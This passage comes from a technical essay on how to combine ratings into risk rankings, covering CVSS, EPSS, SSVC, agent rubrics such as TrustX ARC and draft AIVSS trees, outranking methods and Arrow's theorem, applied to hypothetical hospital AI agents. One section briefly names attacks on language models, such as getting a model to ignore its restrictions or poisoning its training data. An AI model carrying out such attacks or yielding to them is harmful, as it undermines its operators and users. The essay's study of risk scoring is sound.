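FIRST took a different approach in version 4, released in 2023. It sorted about 15 million possible combinations of levels into 270 groups and asked experts to compare combinations that represented the groups. The comparisons gave an order from least to most severe, and FIRST fitted the scores to that order, with small adjustments within each group. This resembles conjoint measurement, because the experts judged whole combinations and nobody had to justify a separate code for each level. But the new order still reflects the experts' opinions of severity, not a count of attacks.

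### How consistently people score

Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four common types of flaw each. The participants disagreed especially about the attacker's location, whether a user had to take part, and Scope. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of those 59 changed at least one of their four severity ratings. If changes were independent, a one-in-four chance of changing each rating would produce that figure.

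The definitions seem to be more of a problem than the raters, because the features of CVSS explained errors better than work experience did. Of those surveyed, 30 per cent had never read the documentation. Although 85 per cent considered CVSS inconsistent, 80 per cent found it useful. Wunder and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of 384 participants using CVSS version 2, in which 38 per cent of the scores fell in a different severity category from the one in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

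### Scores and observed attacks

FIRST states that CVSS measures severity and that people should not use it to measure risk. Many security teams still use it to decide what to fix first, so it is fair to ask whether high scores go to the flaws attackers exploit.

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared four systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Besides CVSS, they used SSVC, a decision tree that recommends an action; EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days; and the Exploitability Index, which uses a neural network. After they sorted the scores into categories, the systems agreed with each other about as much as they would by chance. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four. CVSS was hard to use as a ranking because so many flaws tied that a request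 for its top 20 returned 198.

The researchers used a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as their record of real attacks. It contained 13 of the 600 flaws. CVSS gave 12 of the 13 a score of at least 7, while the Exploitability Index gave 6 of them a comparable score. EPSS gave 9 of them a probability of exploitation below 10 per cent and had no score for 3.

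The CVSS result is weaker than it looks because more than half of the 600 flaws scored at least 7. A team that fixed all of those would have found fewer than one exploited flaw in every 25. Also, only 13 flaws were exploited, so the 95 per cent interval for the share of exploited flaws with high scores is wide, from about 64 per cent to nearly 100. SSVC can't be tested on this list because the researchers used the same catalogue as one of its inputs.

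Koscinski and colleagues then examined EPSS on all 1,226 flaws in the catalogue. Before being listed, only 19.9 per cent of the flaws had reached a forecast probability of 50 per cent, and 22.4 per cent had no score. The researchers conclude that EPSS is unreliable as a predictor on its own. EPSS seldom gave a confident warning, but it could still rank flaws well. Only about 2 per cent of the Microsoft flaws were in the catalogue, so a forecast of 10 per cent would already mark a flaw as unusually dangerous. A full test would also include flaws that nobody exploited, and check whether attackers exploit about a tenth of the flaws with a 10 per cent forecast.

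Hellsten and colleagues studied 659 records of security flaws, using a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. For the 113 flaws with complete scores in both versions of CVSS, the average rose from 6.37 in version 2 to 7.55 in version 3. Each flaw's two scores differed by 1.52 points on average and by 5.7 at most. A commercial system, IronMiner, had the same average as version 3 but ranked the flaws differently, so matching averages are weak evidence that two systems agree. IronMiner's rankings were closer to those of EPSS, with a correlation of 0.77.

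This comparison can't show which system is right, because it only compares scores with other scores. Three of the six authors work for Lockheed Martin, which makes IronMiner. The authors report that IronMiner identifies 87.3 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, but its developers had fitted the model to predict which flaws were in that catalogue. Flaws added later would be a better test.

Koscinski and colleagues warn that averaging scores from different systems may amplify noise, but Hellsten and colleagues suggest a weighted average of CVSS, EPSS and SSVC, with SSVC's four recommendations coded 2, 5, 8 and 10. They call it an aid to setting priorities, not an objective measure of risk. As written, the formula combines CVSS scores from 0 to 10 with EPSS probabilities from 0 to 1, so with equal weights, the difference between no chance of an attack and a certain attack would count as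 much as one CVSS point.

### Scores for attacks on AI systems

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) was an early attempt to test conventional scores on AI. The researchers collected 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, such as tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions or planting corrupted training data. Three AI systems, including GPT-4o, rated each attack with CVSS, SSVC and two other methods. The researchers averaged the three ratings of each factor, rounded the result and checked the reasoning themselves.

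The scores varied little between attacks, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many of the factors are poorly suited to such attacks. But the attacks could also have been about equally dangerous. The researchers measured how much the scores varied but had no record of the damage each attack had done, so they could not tell which explanation was right or test the scores' criterion validity.

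The ratings were uncertain. On nine ordinary software flaws with published ratings, the AI systems matched all the published CVSS levels for seven but all the published SSVC levels for only one. The CVSS ratings had been public for years, so the systems' training data may have included some of them.

Agent scores need a different test that checks whether higher-scoring agents later do more harm. Findings from older fields have to stand in for now, and some apply to agents better than others. The arithmetic applies fully. When likelihood and severity multiply and tend to move in opposite directions, averaging levels can reverse the order of agents, just as it does for hazards A, B and C. The inconsistency between raters probably applies too, because professionals disagree about CVSS even after several revisions of its definitions, and agent rubrics are much newer. This inconsistency directly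 affects OWASP's agent score, which starts from a conventional severity score. The figures on exploitation apply least, because they depend on what attackers choose to do, and X can delete the wrong scan without an attacker.

### Testing an agent score

In a proper test, at least two people would rate each agent before it went into use. They would not see each other's ratings, and preferably would not know which score triggers extra controls. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrix* cautions that experts who know the matrix may bias their estimates, consciously or not. People who had not seen the scores would then record every incident for a year or more, in units such as lost records, injured patients or hours of repair work. They would also record how often each agent acted, because a busy agent has more chances to do harm.

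The test would need many agents, since serious incidents are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents cause a serious incident, and the score ranks the harmful agent above the harmless one in 70 per cent of pairs. The 95 per cent interval would still run from about 57 to 83 per cent. This would show that the score does better than chance, but not that it does better than a simpler rule, such as counting the high ratings or using the autonomy rating alone. No single hospital runs that many agents, so organisations would have to pool their records.

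Controls added in response to a score make it harder to check that score against recorded incidents. Suppose that, without these controls, Y would cause ten incidents a year and X four. The hospital responds to Y's score of 2.5 by adding controls that prevent eight of its ten incidents. The record then shows two incidents for Y and four for X, so the score looks wrong because the hospital acted on it.

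Researchers could correct for this by comparing agents on either side of the threshold. With four equally weighted dimensions, the closest possible scores are 2.25 and 2.5. If the score tracks risk at all, agents with these scores should be similar in risk on average, but only those at 2.5 must have the controls. Comparing many of them would give a rough estimate of how much harm the controls prevent, and researchers could add that harm back before judging the ranking.

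## Rules that do not let ratings offset each other

Incident records of this kind will take years to collect. Some organisations would also object to averages whatever the records showed, because they do not want a good rating for following fixed rules to offset a bad rating for permanently losing scans. They can choose a rule that never lets good ratings offset a bad one, or one that allows it only where somebody has decided that it should. These rules rank X and Y differently. Ranking by the worst rating ties them, breaking the tie by the next-worst ratings puts Y first, and starting with irreversibility puts X first.

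### The maximum rule

The maximum rule gives each system the worst rating it has on any dimension. X and Y each have at least one high rating, so both get a high overall rating.

The maximum rule makes sense where a single defect is enough to cause harm. A hotel without fire exits is dangerous even if its beams are sound. But agents often do harm through a combination of properties. Permanent deletion is much less dangerous when a person approves every deletion, but under the maximum rule it gets the same rating with or without approval.

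The rule also needs "high" to be equally bad on every dimension, since recoding the dimensions separately can put either X or Y first.

Even with comparable levels, classing agents by their worst rating puts most combinations of ratings in the top class. Of the 81 possible sets of ratings on the hospital's four dimensions, 65 include a high, 15 have medium as their worst rating and one is low throughout. Longer rubrics put more agents in the top class. If each dimension independently has a 10 per cent chance of a high, 34 per cent of agents get at least one high on a rubric with four dimensions and 72 per cent on one with twelve, although the agents are no more dangerous. Mistakes add up in the same way, so an assessor who wrongly gives a high 5 per cent of the time will put 46 per cent of harmless agents in the top class on a rubric with twelve dimensions.

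Engineers also get no credit for partial improvements. If they made X's deletions recoverable, X would still be high because nobody watches it.

### Breaking ties with leximax

Leximax keeps the worst rating as the main test but uses the others to break ties. The assessor sorts each system's ratings from worst to mildest, compares the worst ratings, then the next worst, and stops at the first difference. X's sorted ratings are 3, 3, 2, 1 and Y's are 3, 3, 2, 2, so Y ranks as riskier than X. The idea comes from the maximin rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *An overview of lexicographic choice under uncertainty* (1989) covers several extensions of that rule.

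On the hospital's rubric, leximax sorts the 81 sets of ratings into 15 classes instead of three. It relies even more on levels being comparable across dimensions, because every tie-break compares ratings from different dimensions. If the hospital decided that unreviewed rule changes were only as bad as a medium on another dimension, and changed nothing else, Y would have one high and X two, so X would rank first.

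With four dimensions, leximax gives the same order as an average with low coded as 0, medium as 1 and high as 5. Adopting it therefore means accepting that one high is worse than four mediums, or than twelve mediums on a rubric with twelve dimensions. A medium on one dimension can still offset a medium on another.

### TrustX ARC's unused average

Liu and colleagues calculate the mean of twelve ratings from 1 to 3 and defend it as a way to separate medium-risk agents from low-risk ones. Their tiers work as follows:

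- **Low:** every rating is 1 and the mean is below 1.5.
- **Medium:** the worst rating is 2, or the mean is at least 1.5.
- **High:** any rating is 3.

TrustX ARC is a maximum rule because the mean never changes the tier. If every rating is 1, the mean is 1, so the extra condition for the low tier always holds. A mean of 1.5 or more requires at least one rating of 2 or 3. If the worst rating is 2, the agent is already medium, and if it is 3, the agent is already high. This is also true when some dimensions don't apply to an agent and the assessor averages the rest.

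It adds one separate test, based on the five-level autonomy scale. An agent at level 5, where the user can only monitor, is in the high tier whatever its other ratings are. Such an agent will usually have a 3 for autonomy in the main rubric anyway, as both level 5 examples do. Levels 3 and 4 raise an agent to medium if it is "borderline" between low and medium. Only one set of ratings is in the low tier, so this part of the test changes the tier for at most that set, and its mean of exactly 1 is not close to the 1.5 boundary.

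Twelve dimensions with three levels each allow 3¹² = 531,441 sets of ratings. Only 2¹² = 4,096 of them contain no 3. If we ignore the autonomy test, 527,345 sets (99.2 per cent) are high, 4,095 are medium and one is low. Real agents won't be spread evenly over these sets, but none of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues rated is low. The table lists these agents in leximax order.

| Agent type | Ratings of 3 | Ratings of 2 | Mean | Tier |
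|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed agents | 4 | 8 | 2.33 | High |
| Physical systems | 4 | 3 | 1.92 | High |
| Agents that call outside services | 2 | 9 | 2.08 | High |
| Decision support | 1 | 3 | 1.42 | High |
| Payments and purchasing | 0 | 3 | 1.25 | Medium |
| Code completion | 0 | 2 | 1.17 | Medium |
| Document assistants | 0 | 2 | 1.17 | Medium |

Leximax and the mean rank physical systems and agents that call outside services in opposite orders. The maximum rule is meant for cases like decision support, which has a low mean but is rated high because of a single 3, given for the regulated medical or financial data it may handle.

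A 3 is probably not equally bad on every dimension. Long-term memory and irreversible actions both get a 3, so an assistant that remembers a user's preferred language between sessions could land in the same tier as a surgical robot. A group of agents takes the highest tier of any member, so adding this assistant to a group of medium-risk agents would make the whole group high-risk.

Liu and colleagues expect the complaint that their scheme is too restrictive. They note that Britain's National Health Service introduced software that listens to medical consultations despite its high-risk features, and that the software now saves clinicians work. They answer that flagging such features early gives developers time to build guardrails, and that products built without regard to governance will not survive once the rules become binding. This is a reasonable argument for being strict with a single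 agent, but the tier doesn't help a board that must review four of the seven types decide which to review first.

The maximum rule is easier to defend if it is used only for screening. A high rating would then mean that someone must look at the separate ratings, not that the agent is as dangerous as every other agent rated high. Liu and colleagues partly take this approach, using a further checklist on matters such as personal data and lending decisions to choose controls without changing the tier.

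### The lexicographic rule

Under a lexicographic rule, the hospital orders its dimensions by importance and compares systems on the most important one, moving to the next only if they tie. X ranks above Y if difficulty of undoing harm comes first, because X has a 3 and Y a 2, but Y ranks above X if reach comes first. The two systems differ on every dimension, so the first dimension always determines the ranking, and each system ranks higher in 12 of the 24 possible orders.

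Fishburn (1974), in *Lexicographic Orders, Utilities and Decision Rules*, surveyed rules of this type. Unlike leximax, they don't require comparing a high on one dimension with a high on another, so the hospital can recode each dimension separately without changing the ranking. The theorem that only single-dimension rules give the same ranking after such recoding covers rules that assign each system an overall number, so it doesn't apply to lexicographic rules, which give only an order. However, the hospital has to agree on which dimension matters most.

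A ranking that rules out trade-offs altogether may have to be lexicographic. Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*, calls a ranking noncompensatory if it depends only on which dimensions favour each system, not on the size of the differences. Fishburn proved that such a ranking must be lexicographic if every dimension has at least three distinct levels and there are no contradictions among the ranking's preferences and ties.

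Suppose the hospital considers autonomy and difficulty of undoing harm equally important, and declares a tie whenever one agent has the higher rating on autonomy and the other has the higher rating on difficulty of undoing harm. Three agents are rated (2, 3), (3, 1) and (1, 2) on these dimensions. The first ties with the second, and the second ties with the third, so the first should also tie with the third. But the first is worse than the third on both dimensions. To avoid this contradiction, one dimension has to take priority.

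The maximum rule and leximax do not meet Fishburn's definition of noncompensatory, because their rankings depend on the levels themselves, not just on which system is worse on each dimension. Both rank (3, 1) above (2, 2) but (2, 1) below (1, 3), although in each pair the first system is worse on the first dimension and better on the second.

The lexicographic rule can also produce questionable rankings. For example, an agent that permanently deletes a staff member's expired parking permits, after that person approves each deletion, would be rated (1, 3, 1, 1). Another agent, which sends every patient instructions about their medicines with nobody watching and rewrites its own rules, would be rated (3, 2, 3, 3). Its rating for difficulty of undoing harm is 2 because staff can partly undo its mistakes. If the rule compares that rating first, it ranks the parking agent as riskier.

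On the hospital's rubric, a weighted sum with weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 gives the same ranking as the lexicographic rule. The leading dimension, irreversibility, gets 67.5 per cent of the total weight and the last gets 2.5 per cent. If ratings are spread evenly and independently over the three levels, irreversibility decides two thirds of all comparisons and the last dimension decides about one in 40. Splitting irreversibility into ten levels would raise its share of comparisons to nine tenths, so measuring it more precisely would further reduce the share decided by the other dimensions.

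The usual reply is to give the first dimension only a few levels and reserve it for serious harm. The hospital could start by asking only whether a mistake could permanently destroy something a patient needs. The parking agent would get a "no", X would get a "yes", and the remaining dimensions would rank the agents within each group. This removes the absurd result, but the ranking then depends heavily on the cutoff between "no" and "yes". If "yes" meant that an agent was expected to destroy at least 10 needed scans a year, an agent expected to destroy 9 would rank as less risky than every agent expected to destroy 10, whatever their other ratings.

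It is tempting to soften this cliff by ignoring small differences. Suppose the hospital moves on to autonomy whenever two agents' expected losses differ by less than 10 scans a year:

- A destroys 20 scans a year and needs approval for every action.
- B destroys 14 and works while someone watches.
- C destroys 8 and works unwatched.

A and B differ by only 6 scans, so they are ranked by autonomy, and B ranks as riskier than A. C ranks as riskier than B for the same reason. But A and C differ by 12 scans, which is enough to rank A as riskier than C, so the ranking is circular. Fishburn notes that judgements about what counts as a significant difference can cause this. Fixed boundaries prevent circular rankings, but they again let a small difference across a boundary change the ranking.

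### Vetoes and decision trees

A veto is a rating on one dimension that settles or blocks a verdict regardless of the other ratings. Under the maximum rule, a rating of high on any dimension is a veto. A decision tree lets the hospital be more selective about which ratings are vetoes. Staff answer a series of questions, each answer determines what they consider next, and every path ends in a predetermined verdict.

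Trees can also handle dimensions that interact, as in the archiving and deleting versions of X, which no weighted sum could rank as the hospital wanted. Leximax ranks the archiving versions in the wrong order, but a tree can rank all four correctly. With this tree, staff first ask whether they can restore what the agent removes. If they can, they rank by reach, and if they can't, they rank by autonomy.

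Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a set of such trees for deciding how soon to fix a software flaw. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. It is "stakeholder-specific" because software suppliers and the organisations that run the software use different trees. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* sets out the current tree for organisations that run the software.

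| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Has anyone exploited the flaw? | No evidence; public proof of concept; active attacks |
| How exposed is the system? | Small; controlled; open |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | No; yes |
| How bad is the effect on safety and on the organisation's mission? | Low; medium; high; very high |

Seven of the 72 combinations of answers lead to "defer", 42 to "scheduled" (fix it during regular maintenance), 20 to "out-of-cycle" (fix it at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary) and three to "immediate", which can mean pausing normal operations. A maximum rule would put 60 of the 72 combinations in the top class, because each has the worst answer to at least one question.

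### An insulin pump in the tree

CERT/CC's *Worked Example* follows a fictional hospital that gives patients insulin pumps with a real flaw. An attacker can record the pump's radio signals and replay them, which could make the pump deliver insulin the patient doesn't need.

The analyst first rates exploitation. They find no attack code or reported attacks, but recording and replaying signals is a standard technique, so they choose "public proof of concept". Exposure is harder to rate. An attacker normally has to be near the patient, which suggests "small", but a phone app that connects to the pump might offer another way in, which suggests "controlled". The analyst chooses "small" because most patients have not installed the app.

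The analyst then considers the hospital's mission. If an attacker can turn a pump against a patient, an essential function has failed, although surgery and emergency care would continue. A severe error in blood sugar can kill within hours, but the safety harm is "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" if the hospital monitors its patients well enough to save them in time. The case description does not include enough information about monitoring to decide this, and CERT/CC thinks that is probably why people who tested the tree disagreed about safety. The example assumes that monitoring is adequate and reaches the decision "out-of-cycle".

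That result comes from the first version of SSVC. The current tree, which combines mission and safety into one question and adds the question about automation, gives a different result. Failure of an essential function makes the combined impact at least medium. With a public proof of concept and small exposure, any impact of medium or worse leads to "scheduled", whether or not attackers can automate the attack. A flaw that might kill a patient would therefore wait for regular maintenance. If attacks began and the impact was high, the decision would rise to "out-of-cycle".

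So SSVC does let good ratings offset bad ones. Small exposure lowers the priority of a potentially fatal flaw, just as a low code would lower an average. But in SSVC somebody chose the verdict for this combination of ratings, and the hospital can find the row and change it. Readers can also catch mistakes. For example, CERT/CC's notes on the tree suggest that a very high impact leads to "out-of-cycle" even without evidence of exploitation, but the table gives that verdict in only one of the six rows that fit this description, where the system is open and attackers can automate the attack.

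A veto at one step can also have no effect on the final verdict. In the shorter decision tree that CISA (2022) published for American governments and operators of critical infrastructure, irreversible harm to the public always produces a "high" rating for mission and well-being. But the verdict is still "Track", which means fixing the flaw on the standard timetable, if nobody has published an exploit, attackers can't automate the attack, and it would give them only partial control. The tree has no "unknown" option, so CISA's analysts choose the most reasonable assumption when they don't know an answer, and a guess can lead to the same verdict as a well-established fact.

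Trees with few outcomes also leave many ties, so a hospital with 40 "scheduled" flaws still needs some way to order them. Koscinski and colleagues found the same problem with scoring categories.

### The unfinished agent version

In version 0.8 of its scoring system, OWASP describes working with industry and academic partners on a tree of this kind for agents, using an SSVC method that would complement the score rather than replace it. The vendor Spektion reports that OWASP offers a calculator that includes SSVC outcomes. The published tree, CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, is still a draft, and its introduction is a placeholder that reads "AIVSS is... TODO WRITE ME".

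The tables are more developed. The final one has 27 rows and combines the state of exploitation with two ratings. The first rates the damage that a compromised agent could cause as contained, significant or critical. The second is the agent's impact level. A "copilot" works under human oversight and can't execute code, a "specialist" has significant autonomy within a defined field, and a "prime mover" has broad autonomy and can direct other systems or modify its own logic.

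*AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft* (ahouseholder, 2025) bases its impact level on twelve factors, including autonomy, memory and opacity. If every factor has three levels, a single table would need 531,441 rows, as many as there are sets of ratings in TrustX ARC. The draft instead sorts the factors into three groups of four, each with its own table. These tables have 243 rows in total, and there are 27 more for combining the groups and 27 for the final verdict. People can check these 297 rows by hand. However, the later tables contain only a summary of each group, so nobody can write a verdict for one particular combination of, say, poor logs and powerful tools.

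CERT/CC's draft *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* combines the ratings of the three groups in a table, but doesn't state the rule the table follows. An agent is a prime mover exactly when at least two of the three groups have the worst rating. It is a copilot when no group has the worst rating and at most one has the middle rating. Every other agent is a specialist. A single worst rating therefore rules out "copilot" but can't make an agent a prime mover by itself. For example, an agent that can do almost anything without supervision, but works in a narrow setting and keeps good records, is a specialist under this table and high in TrustX ARC.

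The final table does contain a strong veto. If a prime mover could cause critical damage, any flaw in it gets "immediate", even if nobody has found a way to exploit the flaw. All of that agent's flaws therefore tie at the top, and its operators would have to rank them some other way.

A more basic gap for the hospital is that the draft has no direct question about whether people can undo what an agent has done. Making X's deletions recoverable would change the verdict on a flaw in X only if an assessor happened to count the permanent loss of scans when rating the damage X could cause.

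## Outranking: comparing risks in pairs

Outranking methods need fewer judgements than CERT/CC's tables, which require a written verdict for every combination of ratings. The assessor compares two systems at a time, adds up the weights of the dimensions on which the first is at least as bad as the second, and checks whether any remaining dimension gives a strong reason against ranking the first as at least as bad overall.

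Bouyssou's *Outranking Methods* dates this approach to France in the late 1960s, when analysts had trouble applying scores to practical problems. The best-known family of outranking methods is ELECTRE, which Bernard Roy began in 1968.

### Concordance and veto

For risks, "X outranks Y" means that X is at least as risky as Y. The oldest version, ELECTRE I, tests this in three steps:

1. Add the weights of the dimensions on which X's rating is at least as bad as Y's, where all the weights together make 1. The sum is the *concordance*.
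2. Compare the concordance with a threshold, such as 0.6. If it is lower, X does not outrank Y.
3. Look at the dimensions on which X is milder. If X is so much milder on one of them that the hospital would reject the claim whatever the other ratings were, that dimension has a veto, and X does not outrank Y. The technical term for such opposition is *discordance*.

The assessor then repeats the test with X and Y swapped. If only one system outranks the other, it is riskier. If each outranks the other, they tie. If neither does, they are *incomparable*.

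X has the ratings (3, 3, 2, 1) and Y has (2, 2, 3, 3). With equal weights, X is at least as bad as Y on autonomy and difficulty of undoing harm, which gives it a concordance of 0.5. Y also has a concordance of 0.5, because it is at least as bad as X on reach and changing rules. Neither reaches the threshold of 0.6, so the two systems are incomparable. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, X has a concordance of 0.7 and Y has 0.3, so X outranks Y.

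A veto can still change that result. The hospital might decide that an agent with fixed rules, like X, can never outrank one that rewrites its own rules without review, like Y. Y's concordance is only 0.3, too low for it to outrank X, so neither system would outrank the other and they would be incomparable again.

Analysts often state a veto as a difference between codes, such as "two or more". With codes of 1, 2 and 3, this rule blocks only comparisons between low and high. With codes of 1, 3 and 4, it would also block comparisons between low and medium, even though no one's judgment of the agents had changed. This form of veto treats differences between codes as distances. Bouyssou points out that the numbers are only a convenience, because the method just needs a list of the pairs of levels that are too far apart. The hospital's rubric has only three pairs of levels per dimension, so staff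 can name the ones that are too far apart.

### Weights as votes

In an average, the weights determine how many levels on one criterion offset a level on another. In ELECTRE, if X is worse than Y on autonomy, X gets the full weight of autonomy whether the gap is one level or four. Switching to the five-level autonomy scale, which made the two averages equal at 2.75, therefore leaves every concordance unchanged.

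Quite different weights can produce the same verdicts, because only whether a sum of weights reaches the threshold matters. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.6, three groups of dimensions reach the threshold with no dimension to spare: autonomy with difficulty of undoing harm, autonomy with reach, and the three dimensions other than autonomy. Difficulty and reach are interchangeable in this list, so the hospital could swap their weights of 0.3 and 0.2 without changing any verdict, and a committee doesn't need to debate which of the two gets the larger weight.

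It could also skip the weights and write the list directly. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) develops ways to find such a list by asking people to classify concrete cases. Asking them how important each dimension is would be unreliable, because the same weights mean different things in different models. Four dimensions allow 168 possible lists and seven allow more than 2.4 trillion, so the analyst has to choose the questions well.

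Some reasonable lists don't fit any set of weights. Suppose the hospital thinks that autonomy and difficulty together are enough, and so are reach and changing rules, but that autonomy and reach are not enough, and neither are difficulty and changing rules. The first two pairs contain each dimension once, and so do the last two, so both sets of pairs have the same total weight. That total would have to be at least twice the threshold, because the first two pairs each reach it, and also less than twice the threshold, because the last two each fall short.

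Later versions of ELECTRE also disregard small differences. *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010), a review that Roy co-wrote, compares two options scored out of ten on four equally weighted criteria, where higher is better. The first has 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second has 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. Their means are 8.125 and 8.1, so the first ranks higher, but raising the second option's 7.3 to 7.5 reverses the order. In the review's ELECTRE version, an option keeps a criterion's full weight if it is behind by up to 1 point, and part of the weight if it is behind by between 1 and 2 points. The first option then has a concordance of 0.75 and the second 0.9 (the review prints 0.8, but its four terms add up to 0.9), and raising the 7.3 to 7.5 changes neither. A veto for shortfalls above 3 points also stops the first option from outranking the second, because the first is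 3.1 points behind on the last criterion.

These thresholds are again differences between scores. Figueira and colleagues accept that results are not fully meaningful on an ordinal scale when a difference counts only in part. That may be tolerable for scores out of ten that come from measurements, but on a three-level rubric it would reintroduce the distances between levels that the hospital was trying to avoid.

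### From pairs to a ranking

Comparing systems in pairs does not by itself rank them all. Suppose the hospital has a third system, Z, which sends appointment reminders for one department and is rated (2, 2, 2, 1). With equal weights and a threshold of 0.6, X and Y both outrank Z, and Z outranks neither. ELECTRE I selects a group of systems in which none outranks another and every system outside the group is outranked by at least one inside it. Here the group is X and Y, so staff would review both before Z. ELECTRE II and III produce rankings, but these may leave some pairs unordered.

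The hospital's rubric allows 3,240 pairs of different ratings. With equal weights, a threshold of 0.6 and no vetoes, one system is riskier in 2,187 pairs, the two tie in 810 and they are incomparable in 243. If every gap between low and high triggers a veto, the number of incomparable pairs triples to 729.

The ties are more worrying. Suppose engineers make X's deletions partly recoverable and change nothing else. The new version is still at least as bad as the old one on three of the four dimensions, so each outranks the other and they tie. An average would reflect the improvement. Figueira and colleagues consider ELECTRE better suited to more than five dimensions, up to 12 or 13, but adding dimensions makes this problem worse. With twelve equally weighted dimensions, an agent could improve by one level on four of them and still tie with its previous version. The hospital would need an extra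 rule that a system ranks higher than another if it is at least as bad on every dimension and worse on at least one.

PROMETHEE is a related family of methods, and one of them, PROMETHEE II, always produces a complete ranking. For each dimension, a preference function P turns the difference between two ratings into a number from 0 to 1. As *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) sets out the method, the analyst adds these numbers up with the weights w,

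π(a, b) = sum over dimensions of w × P(rating of a − rating of b),

and then ranks each of the m systems by its net flow,

φ(a) = [1 / (m − 1)] × sum over the other systems b of [π(a, b) − π(b, a)].

PROMETHEE II has no veto, and its ranking depends heavily on the choice of P. If any positive difference counts as 1, only the order of the ratings matters, and X and Y tie under equal weights. If one level counts as 0.5 and two levels as 1, π(X, Y) is 0.25 and π(Y, X) is 0.375, so Y ranks higher. With this second choice of P, the method ranks any number of systems exactly as the weighted mean of the codes 1, 2 and 3 does, so an organisation that adopted it to avoid averaging could end up with the same ranking.

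### Majorities that form a circle

Consider three agents that the hospital rates on three equally weighted dimensions.

| Agent | Autonomy | Difficulty of undoing harm | Reach | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| K | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| L | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

J is worse than K on autonomy and difficulty. K is worse than L on autonomy and reach. L is worse than J on difficulty and reach. Each of these comparisons has a concordance of two thirds, so at a threshold of 0.6 the agents outrank one another in a circle, and the hospital cannot say which is riskiest. Groups of test runs formed a similar circle when the hospital compared them run by run, but here each agent has only one rating on each dimension. Raising the threshold to 0.7 or adding a veto for gaps between low and high breaks the circle, but either change makes all three agents incomparable.

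Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for such circles in published results for 23 language models on a 57-subject exam. The results concern ability and cost rather than risk, but the structure is the same, with metrics in place of dimensions. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. A search through sets of three metrics found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

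This makes circles seem more common than they are, because a search through many combinations will find even rare cases. In 83 smaller sets of models, majorities gave a consistent ranking about 94 per cent of the time across all the combinations of metrics tested. The figure was 100 per cent when the metrics were three measures of accuracy, but 81 per cent when they were one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. The hospital's dimensions are closer to the second case, because they are supposed to capture different things.

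### Arrow's theorem with dimensions as voters

The circle is an old problem in voting, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow later showed that it is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, concerns methods that combine several people's rankings into one. With dimensions in place of people and agents in place of candidates, its conditions are:

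- The method works whatever order each dimension puts the agents in.
- It always produces a complete ranking, possibly with ties but never with a circle.
- An agent that is worse than another on every dimension ranks as riskier.
- The order of two agents depends only on how each dimension orders those two.
- No single dimension always gets its way.

If there are at least three agents and the number of dimensions is finite, no method meets all five conditions.

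J, K and L show why. Suppose a method meets the first four conditions, and autonomy and difficulty together prevail over reach, so J ranks above K. Only difficulty puts L above K, so if the method ranks L above K, difficulty has prevailed alone against the other two dimensions. Otherwise, K ranks at least as high as L, so J must also rank above L. Only autonomy puts J above L, so autonomy has prevailed alone. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny prove in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding* that a dimension that prevails alone on one pair of agents prevails on every pair.

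An organisation therefore has to either let one dimension dominate, as the lexicographic rule does, or give up the guarantee of a complete ranking, as majorities do. Weakening that guarantee slightly does not help much. Bouyssou and colleagues report that if the method has to be consistent about which agents are riskier but not about which ones tie, a small group of dimensions determines the result when they agree, and each can block a verdict when they don't. In their example with six voters, a verdict needs a total weight of more than 0.7. Two voters have weights of 0.4 each and the other four have 0.05 each, so the two heavier voters form such a group.

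The first condition is easier to question, because real ratings do not take every possible pattern. If staff can line up the agents in one order so that risk on each dimension rises to a single peak and then falls, majorities cannot form a circle, provided there is an odd number of equally weighted dimensions. Gordienko and colleagues recommend testing for this and similar patterns before relying on pairwise majorities.

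The remaining assumption is that the method receives only rankings. Arrow saw no use for more than rankings because he thought nobody could compare the strength of one person's preference with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he overlooked the possibility of grades, which offer a way to avoid the theorem's result. A level such as "high" is a grade. If it means the same on every dimension, the maximum rule and leximax both rank all agents without letting one dimension dominate. Averaging also avoids Arrow's result, because it uses the codes as well as the order. This is an advantage over majorities, but it depends on information that recoding showed the hospital might not have.

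### Rankings that change when an agent is added

Methods that do not meet the fourth condition can reverse the order of two agents when a third is added. Suppose the hospital uses equal weights and the version of PROMETHEE in which any difference counts fully. Alongside X and Y, it has an agent W, which books rooms for individual members of staff and is rated (2, 2, 1, 1). X then has a net flow of 0.375 and Y has 0.25, so X ranks first.

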